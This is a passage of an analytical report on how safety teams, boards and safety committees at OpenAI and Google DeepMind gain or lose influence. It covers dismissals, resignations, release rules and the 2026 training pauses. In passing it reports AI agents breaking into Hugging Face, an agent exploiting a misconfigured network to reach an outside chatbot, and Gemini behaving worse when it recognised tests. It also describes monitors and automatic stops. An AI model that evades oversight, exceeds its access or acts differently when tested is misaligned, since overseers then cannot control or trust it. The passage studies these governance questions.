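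Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it, since every subject leader reports to her. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, whereas a head of Preparedness could work full time on catastrophic risks. Some of those risks also span more than one subject. A model that is good at both hacking and AI research might be more dangerous than a specialist in either would conclude alone, so somebody has to combine their findings.

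OpenAI's statement did not mention Scandinaro, who had become head of Preparedness only six months earlier. It is unclear whether he kept the title, took charge of one of the subjects or moved to something else. His current role matters more than whether the word "team" still applies. OpenAI's denial is largely right if he still oversees all the subject leaders' work, but the Financial Times' description is closer to the truth if nobody below Jain does, even if the researchers are all still doing the same jobs.

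Either way, the work continued, even if it was dispersed. The change might have improved the tests, if specialists in biology now sit with the people building the models. But it probably weakened the specialists' access to the top of the company, because they now report through Jain, Glaese and Chen. OpenAI has not made public where the head of Preparedness ranked, so it is unclear whether the specialists' reporting line used to be shorter.

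### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni both worked on monitorability, which is how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Both also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

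OpenAI first accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not publicly described any of them.

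The researchers have been more specific. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The company told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their defence on 8 October in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to a news site that had reported on a new type of model that was harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told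 the executive within minutes. Rumours also linked the three to a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

Korbak's account and OpenAI's can be partly reconciled, since a company can want an employee to talk to an outside evaluator and still object to what he passes on. The three conceded that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. Korbak may have broken a rule that was clear to his managers, or the rule may have become clear only afterwards. Without knowing what information was involved, an outsider can't tell which. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Achiam, by then a former employee himself, made a similar point. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he thought the kind of information mattered a great deal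 in judging such a damaging step.

Balesni's case is the most informative about patronage. He had been trying to get rival companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable, which meant talking to many outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. If that is accurate, he had the kind of informal backing that lets safety staff do unusual work, and he still lost his job. His supporters may have been unable to protect him, may have seen evidence that changed their minds, or may never have supported the project as firmly as he thought.

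A formal rule might not have saved him either. If OpenAI's account is right, any sensible system of protection would have allowed the dismissals. But such a system could require someone outside the chain of command to see the evidence before an employee is fired. The three wrote to the oversight bodies only after losing their jobs, and there is no public sign that any of those bodies reviewed the decision beforehand. The researchers themselves made a modest request for OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

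It is too soon to judge the effect on their former colleagues. The letter says 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI, so open concern about speed was not rare at the company. Those employees might still be reluctant to discuss a particular model with an outsider, which is more delicate. METR's future access would be one sign of this. In September Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit that access.

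### Robinson's case against the culture

Two days after the firings became public, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had helped draft the company's current safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He blamed the company's culture and argued that a missing rule was not the main problem, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

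Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. He accepted that this had worked for earlier products. But the method relies on occasional failures, and these get bigger as the systems become more powerful. He thought advanced AI needed the kind of care taken with nuclear reactors and aircraft, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster.

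The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026) relays more of Robinson's essay. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down. He also described an incident after the Hugging Face break-in in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours.

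That example supports Robinson only in part. A slow response may reflect a culture in which people are used to alarms and reluctant to interrupt training, or it may reflect the lack of a rule requiring the system to halt the run automatically. The careful habits Robinson admires in aviation developed alongside compulsory standards, independent accident investigations and regulators who can ground a plane. If OpenAI copied only the habits, a change of leadership or a difficult quarter could undo them.

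Robinson seems to have doubted that the company could change from within. He wrote that its staff were too rushed to consider major changes, and concluded that the push for safety had to come from outside. He proposed that AI companies draw more on the expertise of industries with long experience of dangerous technology, and learn how to make models behave safely when unobserved before building much stronger ones.

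OpenAI responded that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had paused some training that summer and autumn. Those pauses show that the company does sometimes slow down, but Robinson's complaint was about how it works when there is no emergency.

His testimony deserves more weight than most resignation essays because it reflects badly on the safety rules and reports he spent years writing, which he had every reason to believe mattered. It is still one person's view, and in that job he would have seen more of launches than of the decisions executives made in private. Some online commenters suspected that people in his position raise moral objections only after their shares have made them rich. That may explain when employees feel able to leave, but it doesn't affect whether they are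 right about the company.

If Robinson is right about OpenAI's culture, a new patron might win a few arguments and a new rule might add a few steps to each launch, but most staff would still treat speed as normal. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left in 2024 and asked his colleagues to change the company's culture. The two men worked on different problems under different managers, so their agreement is some evidence that the problem went beyond any one team losing its leader.

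### What outlasted the leaders

The Preparedness Framework dates from Madry's time and still exists, in a revised form, after several changes of leadership. OpenAI also kept up its evaluations and launch reports. The best evidence that a written rule could lead to real precautions when the team had no obvious champion comes from the months in 2025 when Preparedness had no publicly named head. That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer, and decided as a precaution to treat it as highly capable in biology, which under the framework meant adding stronger safeguards.

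This is good evidence of structure, and better than anything in the history of Superalignment, but it shows that the procedure survived, not necessarily that the team kept its influence. OpenAI can publish a launch report that accurately describes a danger and still release the model the same day. It also has other reasons to keep publishing, because customers and governments want to know what its models can do. It can rewrite the framework, as it did in 2025, and its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The strongest evidence of influence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because of a test result when its executives wanted to go ahead, but outsiders rarely learn enough to identify one.

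The table compares the position of safety systems and Preparedness before and after the merger.

| Channel | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | No public budget or headcount | No known cuts; Preparedness work divided by subject |
| Reporting line | Mostly undisclosed | Through Jain and Glaese to the chief research officer |
| Say over release | Test results and advice, which leaders could override | An earlier role promised; no known veto |
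| Access to information | Enough to test new models before launch | Earlier access promised |
| Protection from dismissal | No special protection on record | No special protection on record; three dismissals |

The launch reports may also have depended on one person more than their long run suggests. Robinson oversaw 12 of them, and by his own account he was among the longest-serving people at OpenAI when he left. He was not an executive patron, but someone who knows how to finish a report during a rushed launch can keep a procedure going through several changes of boss. His resignation therefore tests whether the reports can continue without him. On 10 September, less than a month before his essay appeared, he was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency, so OpenAI was then planning to put more people on that work.

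## OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's safety teams can only advise on a launch, but its board can overrule the chief executive or dismiss him. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats.

The board's formal position was very strong. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and the directors owed their duty to the charity's mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) had enough votes to remove Altman, and they also removed Greg Brockman as chair. They accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. No court or regulator overturned the decision. The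 directors gave way because they were about to lose the people they needed to run the company.

### Why the board gave way

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft made the threat credible by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt.

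Aghion and Tirole's model does not account for a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI, because it assumes that a decision takes effect once whoever holds formal authority makes it. The board had the right to choose a chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for that person, and the staff could take the project elsewhere.

The directors might have kept more allies if they had explained themselves. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Employees heard none of this during the crisis, so the board was asking them to accept a drastic decision almost entirely on trust. Even Sutskever signed their letter. It's impossible to know how many employees would have changed sides if they had been told more, especially with so much money at stake.

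The board's defeat is weaker evidence of how it would fare in smaller decisions. Employees would have much less reason to revolt over a launch delayed by a month than over losing a popular chief executive and a share sale in one weekend. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive or do nothing will usually do nothing, so it needs powers it can use without putting the whole company at risk.

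OpenAI's new board initially consisted of Bret Taylor, who was chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the crisis and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

### A committee that OpenAI can't easily abolish

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after closing Superalignment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that board directors would lead it. They included Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to examine his own company's safety. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's practices and advise the full board.

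That September, Altman left the committee. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board. OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with safety and security staff, which gave it a source of information besides the executives it was overseeing. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the committee had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

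At that point OpenAI could still have withdrawn this authority whenever it liked. That became harder in October 2025, when the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the deal. To avoid that, OpenAI made several commitments about safety:

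- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
- The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

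Kolter told the Associated Press that November that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also made those powers more durable. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue that a boss can always take back delegated authority, but Altman can't cancel a commitment to two state officials by himself. Those officials' successors might enforce the commitment less vigorously, and it has not yet faced a serious dispute.

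The overlap between the two boards is a weakness. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, Altman included. If the committee halted a launch and management objected, the committee would need the Foundation directors' support, and most of them would also be responsible for the company's business.

### How a release decision works

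OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether a powerful model is safe to release. Staff test the model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. It can ask for more evidence, including laboratory studies and tests by outside experts.

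A "High" rating means a model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A "Critical" rating means the model could create a threat with no ready precedent. For a model rated High, staff write a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI would prevent the harm and how well those measures work. The advisory group can then recommend release, request further tests or propose stricter conditions. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development.

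The advisory group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone he designates. That person makes the final decision and can accept a risk that the group considers too high. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's safety committee can review the decision and demand information, and the full board can reverse the decision.

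| Step | Who acts | Where the team needs a patron |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety staff | The chief executive or his delegate controls the resources |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints the members and the chair |
| Decision | Chief executive or delegate | Leadership can reject the advice |
| Review | Safety and Security Committee | None in principle, if the committee learns of the problem |
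| Reversal | Full board, or the committee under the 2025 commitments | None in principle, but the directors need enough support to make it stick |

OpenAI's model Astra, released in September 2026, tested these rules at the highest level. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. It explained that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Customers were using Astra by 11 September.

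The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra but let some training continue under its strictest security rules, which could count as compliance if those rules met the standard. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still promising the update on 18 August, so it was setting the standard when it already had a model that needed it. The advisory group was responsible for judging whether the safeguards were good enough, and Altman or his delegate would make the final decision. OpenAI has not made public whether the group voted, or how.

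The chain gives the board's committee a right to intervene but doesn't guarantee that the committee will hear about a problem in time. The first version of the framework did more to keep the board informed. In it, OpenAI (2023) promised the board a monthly report from the Preparedness team and documents it would receive "without needing to proactively ask". Leadership also had to consult the board when choosing the advisory group. The 2025 version contains none of these commitments, although the committee may still get regular reports in practice.

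If the committee learned of half the cases in which leadership wrongly overruled the advisory group, and acted on half of those, it would correct a quarter of the mistakes. A stronger veto would not help with the cases it never learned about.

OpenAI's documents also conflict on who can stop a launch. Under the framework, the board can reverse a decision but the committee can only review it. The commitments to the attorneys general let the committee itself halt a release. These later commitments presumably prevail, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, still refers readers to the older procedure. In a rushed launch, this confusion would help whoever wanted to go ahead.

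### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. The Foundation wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began as a project, and advised the US government on testing advanced models.

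Christiano has a vote only on the board of the nonprofit Foundation and is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both. An observer can normally hear the discussion and see the papers, which helps with the committee's information problem. Microsoft had a similar seat after the 2023 crisis and gave it up in July 2024, but its influence had always come from its money, chips and willingness to hire OpenAI's staff.

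The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so the lack of a vote on the company's board matters less than it seems. A director who votes on the company's commercial plans might also find it harder to judge a launch on safety grounds. The commitments bar the committee's chair from being a company director for much the same reason. Christiano's main difficulty would be winning a majority of the Foundation's board if the committee's orders led to a wider dispute.

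Christiano's expertise strengthens the committee. A director who has done alignment research can ask for tests that management left out, or notice that a safeguard has worked only under easy conditions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority is worth eE(1 − β) to the party that holds it, where e is the chance that this party learns what it needs to know. If Christiano doubled e for the committee, its right to overrule management would be worth twice as much.

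But that gain depends on him personally. OpenAI has no known rule that reserves a committee seat for an alignment researcher, so Christiano's successor could be a general with no interest in alignment or an even better scientist. Christiano could also become a patron for safety staff, using his reputation to get them a hearing when their managers would not. He would be a safer patron than most because he doesn't owe his position to an executive whose launches he might oppose. But staff who relied on him would lose that access when he left.

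The appointment also limited Christiano's government work. He remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but agreed to recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing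 power as the work it monitored.

The announcement does not identify who ordered the August pause or mention the board or its committee. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mia Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety, explained the changes to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This suggests that research leaders carried out the pause, but those who briefed the press may not have made the decision.

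OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) attributes the pause to an AI agent that, while working on a search task, exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company says the pause began on the day of the incident. A board committee would have needed time to meet, so a manager probably ordered the pause, but again it is unclear who gave the order or whether the committee took part.

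A week into that pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

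This delay is the best public evidence that safety staff can affect a launch at OpenAI. It would be stronger evidence if Altman had wanted to release the model. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he was by then calling for the industry to slow down, and that earlier that month he had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A safety team that asks for a delay while the chief executive is publicly asking for the same thing will get it under almost any set of rules.

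OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so a break from training could free some chips for paying customers. Another embarrassing incident could have damaged its planned stock-market listing. These motives make it hard to credit the safety structure for the pauses, though they don't mean the pauses were insincere.

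Toner, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, welcomed the August pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that a developer should delay for as long as it needs to meet a safety standard. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom also thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted.

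The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release, but it may have used its power privately. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever halted a model or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee might also influence executives without using its power, if they fix problems in advance to avoid a confrontation. OpenAI could clear up some of the uncertainty without revealing secrets by publishing a yearly count of the releases the committee had reviewed, delayed and changed.

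### The review rules of November 2026

Most of the problems in 2026 happened during training and testing, before release, when the power to halt a launch is of limited use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run could continue. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the rules for implementing them.

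OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The first review, before internal use, may prove the most useful addition, because a model that leaves the research environment can reach the internet, the company's source code and its staff's Slack messages, and could do a lot of damage there without ever being released.

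According to 日本時事新聞, the rules say the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. These reviews come earlier than the old ones but still depend on the same people. A safety team that lost an argument over internal use would still have to persuade leadership or get the committee's attention.

Under the rules, any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the advisory group decides if people disagree about publishing it. This small formal power is the only one the rules give the group itself, though leadership still appoints its members under the 2025 framework.

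OpenAI also automated part of its emergency response. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job without waiting for a person. A central "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if the Control Room fails.

The September incident shows why the automatic stop matters. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. When the agent contacted the chatbot a month later, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes after that, but the run continued for two and a half hours. This appears to be the delay that David Robinson described when he resigned. If the alert was top-priority,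 staff badly missed the 30-minute deadline. An automatic stop doesn't need a brave employee or a sympathetic executive, but it works only for the dangers its designers anticipated. People still have to judge launches and any risks the monitors can't detect.

### What the committee gives safety staff

The board and its committee add most to safety teams' say over release, and little to their resources or job security.

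| Channel | What the board and its committee add |
|---|---|
| Resources | Nothing on record; leadership funds the safety work |
| Reporting line | Regular contact with the committee, but staff still report to management |
| Say over release | Power to delay or halt a release, with no publicly known use |
| Access to information | The committee can demand reports, but the 2025 framework no longer promises monthly ones |
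| Protection from dismissal | Nothing on record |

The lack of job protection weakens the other channels because the committee needs employees who will tell it what their managers have left out. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, also asked the company in their October letter to the committee not to go ahead with developments that would make its models harder to monitor. The committee could act on that request by requiring safeguards or halting a release, even if it has no say over who works at the company.

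Forlini reported that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. No public reply from the committee is known. The committee may have answered privately, and it would have had good reason not to discuss a personnel dispute in public. It can demand information from the company's leaders, so it could still ask to see the evidence behind the dismissals and then tell employees whether it was satisfied that the three had not lost their jobs for raising safety concerns.

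## Google and DeepMind

Google has had two well-known safety teams whose patrons held very different ranks. Its Ethical AI team, in the research division, studied bias and other harms with the support of Samy Bengio, a research manager. DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, has had an AGI safety team since 2016, supported by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. Ethical AI lost both its leaders and then Bengio between December 2020 and April 2021. DeepMind's team still exists and has grown.

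### A paper that Google wanted withdrawn

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was already known for helping to show that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. Other researchers envied the team for producing work that challenged mainstream AI practice, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors drafted a paper on who benefits from large language models, who is harmed by them, and whether a model can be too big, according to VentureBeat, which obtained the draft. Such models were already helping to run search engines. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper (Fortune, 2020).

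Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff in an email that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" (quoted in AI News, 2021). He complained that Gebru had shared it a day before the deadline, although internal review needed two weeks, and that it had gone to the conference before the reviewers responded. Dissenting employees replied that Google's own process had initially approved the paper, according to Information Age. Dean also mentioned an approval in his email, so the dispute was mostly about whether that approval should have counted.

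Gebru set conditions for taking her name off the paper and wrote that otherwise she would "work on a last date". Dean then announced that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her over an email to colleagues complaining about silencing and slow progress in hiring women (The Next Web, 2020). Even by Dean's account, executives chose to accept a departure that Gebru had made conditional.

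Fortune (2021) reported that Gebru and Mitchell considered Bengio, Gebru's manager, an ally. But Gebru tweeted that her manager's manager had told her staff about her supposed resignation. The decision came from above Bengio, who could support the team only in matters his superiors left to him.

The team seems to have had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, over its publications until senior people took an interest in one paper on a technology important to Google.

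### How the team lost its other leader and its manager

*Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru by the morning of 4 December. Unlike the OpenAI staff who got Sam Altman reinstated three years later, the Google signatories were a small share of their company's workforce, and their letter was a statement of solidarity. Some prominent researchers resigned over the affair, but not enough to change the outcome.

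Mitchell used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021). Google locked her out of her accounts for five weeks and fired her on 19 February 2021. In a statement printed in The National, the company accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote that her team was "being increasingly punished" for its distress at Gebru's firing, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*.

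Google's charge against Mitchell was fairly specific, and many companies would fire a manager who copied colleagues' private data. The firing may still have been related to the dispute, since Mitchell was looking into how Google had treated her co-leader when Google judged her conduct.

The day before firing Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI work under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes this as an attempt to stabilise the groups after months of chaos. Ten teams, including Ethical AI, would report to Croak, and she would report to Dean, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. Ethical AI's reporting line was therefore more unified but still ended with Dean, whose decision the team had protested against.

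On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure and promised to grade executives on their progress on diversity. Gebru said Google now planned to do some of the things she had presumably lost her job for requesting. If she was right, her complaints had some effect on policy, but only after she left.

The reorganisation reduced Bengio's responsibilities by taking the Ethical AI team away from him. Alex Hanna, a team member, complained that it had pushed Bengio out, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. Bengio announced his resignation on 6 April, writing that he looked forward to his next challenge, and did not publicly blame Google.

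Bengio's exit can't explain the team's decline, because the team had already lost both leaders by then. The sequence suggests that a manager's patronage does little for a team once more senior executives turn against it, and that supporting the team may weaken the manager's own standing. In the model, the relevant β is that of the person who makes the decision, however sympathetic the managers below may be.

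In May 2021, Google announced plans to double the number of people studying AI ethics, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. A larger staff can also be more closely controlled, so headcount alone could give too favorable a picture of ethics research at Google that spring.

### DeepMind's bid for legal independence

DeepMind's founders had worried about Google's control since before they sold the company, and they tried to limit it by contract. According to *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, as relayed by 9to5Google, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. This board was separate from Google's external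 advisory council of 2019 and from the outside reviewers of DeepMind Health. DeepMind never disclosed its members, though all three founders were rumoured to be among them.

Giving the board control of AGI was a remarkable concession for Google to make as the buyer, but AGI did not yet exist. Somebody would first have to declare that a system was AGI, and it is unclear who had the right to do so. Until then, the board's power would not help a safety researcher who objected to an ordinary product.

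The founders spent years seeking broader independence from Google. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google objected that independence made little sense after it had spent so much on the lab. In late April 2021, the month Bengio left, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

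DeepMind's founders were probably in their strongest bargaining position before they sold the company to Google. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and computing power, and Google had little to gain from giving up control. The more the founders expected to disagree with Google, the more reason it had to keep control.

Gaining independence would have protected DeepMind's leaders from Google, but safety staff might still have had no protection from those leaders. A nonprofit board might also have proved as weak as OpenAI's did in 2023. Still, an independent DeepMind could have refused some of the reorganisations that followed.

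### Legg's team

DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team looks for technical ways to prevent severe harm from AI. Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, named Legg as the team's "executive sponsor" in a February 2025 Google DeepMind recruitment post. Few companies describe an executive patron so plainly. Legg told an audience in 2023 that he had been thinking about AGI safety for about 20 years (Legg (2023), in *System Two Safety*).

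The team has been reorganised several times. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, in April 2023 but left responsible AI work in Google Research, according to Fortune (2023). DeepMind then created a larger safety organisation under Anca Dragan, who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo and still ran a university lab. The organisation combined long-term research on AGI with work on current problems such as bad medical advice, according to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*. By July 2026 Shah led the AGI team. It is unclear whether Dragan still headed the wider organisation.

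Shah's team grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024, according to Google DeepMind (2024). It then had 30 to 50 people, depending on who counts as a member. Shah wrote in 2025 that a lack of computing power had not held back any of the team's projects. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, was held back by a lack of computing power.

Even in a recruitment post, Shah acknowledged that not everyone at Google took AGI safety seriously and that more urgent work tended to push it aside. He wrote that bureaucracy sometimes blocked the team for silly reasons, and that the team then escalated anything important "to get the right decision". Escalation works only if someone senior is willing to take the team's side, so a patron like Legg may matter most in those cases.

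DeepMind also has two internal review bodies, which it describes in *Responsibility & Safety*. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired it as of early 2026. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, studies extreme risks and makes recommendations, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

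Both councils appear to be advisory, and neither is known to have a veto over launches. Legg chairs the council on extreme risks, so if he left, the team would lose both its patron and the head of its main review body.

### Why the team has lasted

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is the best example of safety influence that rests on structure rather than executive patronage. Shah stressed that quick approval from Legg and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would not have been enough to publish it. The team had to persuade people across Google. That was slow, but a policy with many supporters is harder to drop when one of them leaves.

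*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how the framework has grown since 2024. Its second version added a section on misalignment, and its third added harmful manipulation. Much of the work once belonged to the AGI team but is now spread across many teams at Google. Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with getting Google to start on safeguards well before it needed them. One example is probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Installing them in Gemini, Google's main family of models, took a lot of engineering.

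That part of the team's work would probably continue without Legg. Its research on how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves is less secure, because no product or published rule depends on it yet. The same was true of Superalignment's work at OpenAI.

The team has also avoided the kind of fight that ended Gebru's career at Google. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that it prefers "knowledge over advocacy" and sees its job mainly as settling factual disagreements and developing better methods, though they concede that advocacy matters in some circumstances. The team has published unflattering findings, such as Gemini behaving worse in some tests when it recognised them as tests, but a result like that helps Google improve the model, whereas Gebru and her co-authors had questioned whether anyone should build such large models.

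At least one person in safety research has come into open conflict with Google. Alex Turner resigned after failing, by his own account, to stop the company from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The dispute was about a customer and is not known to have harmed the AGI team, but it suggests that a well-supported research programme brings little influence over Google's larger commercial decisions.

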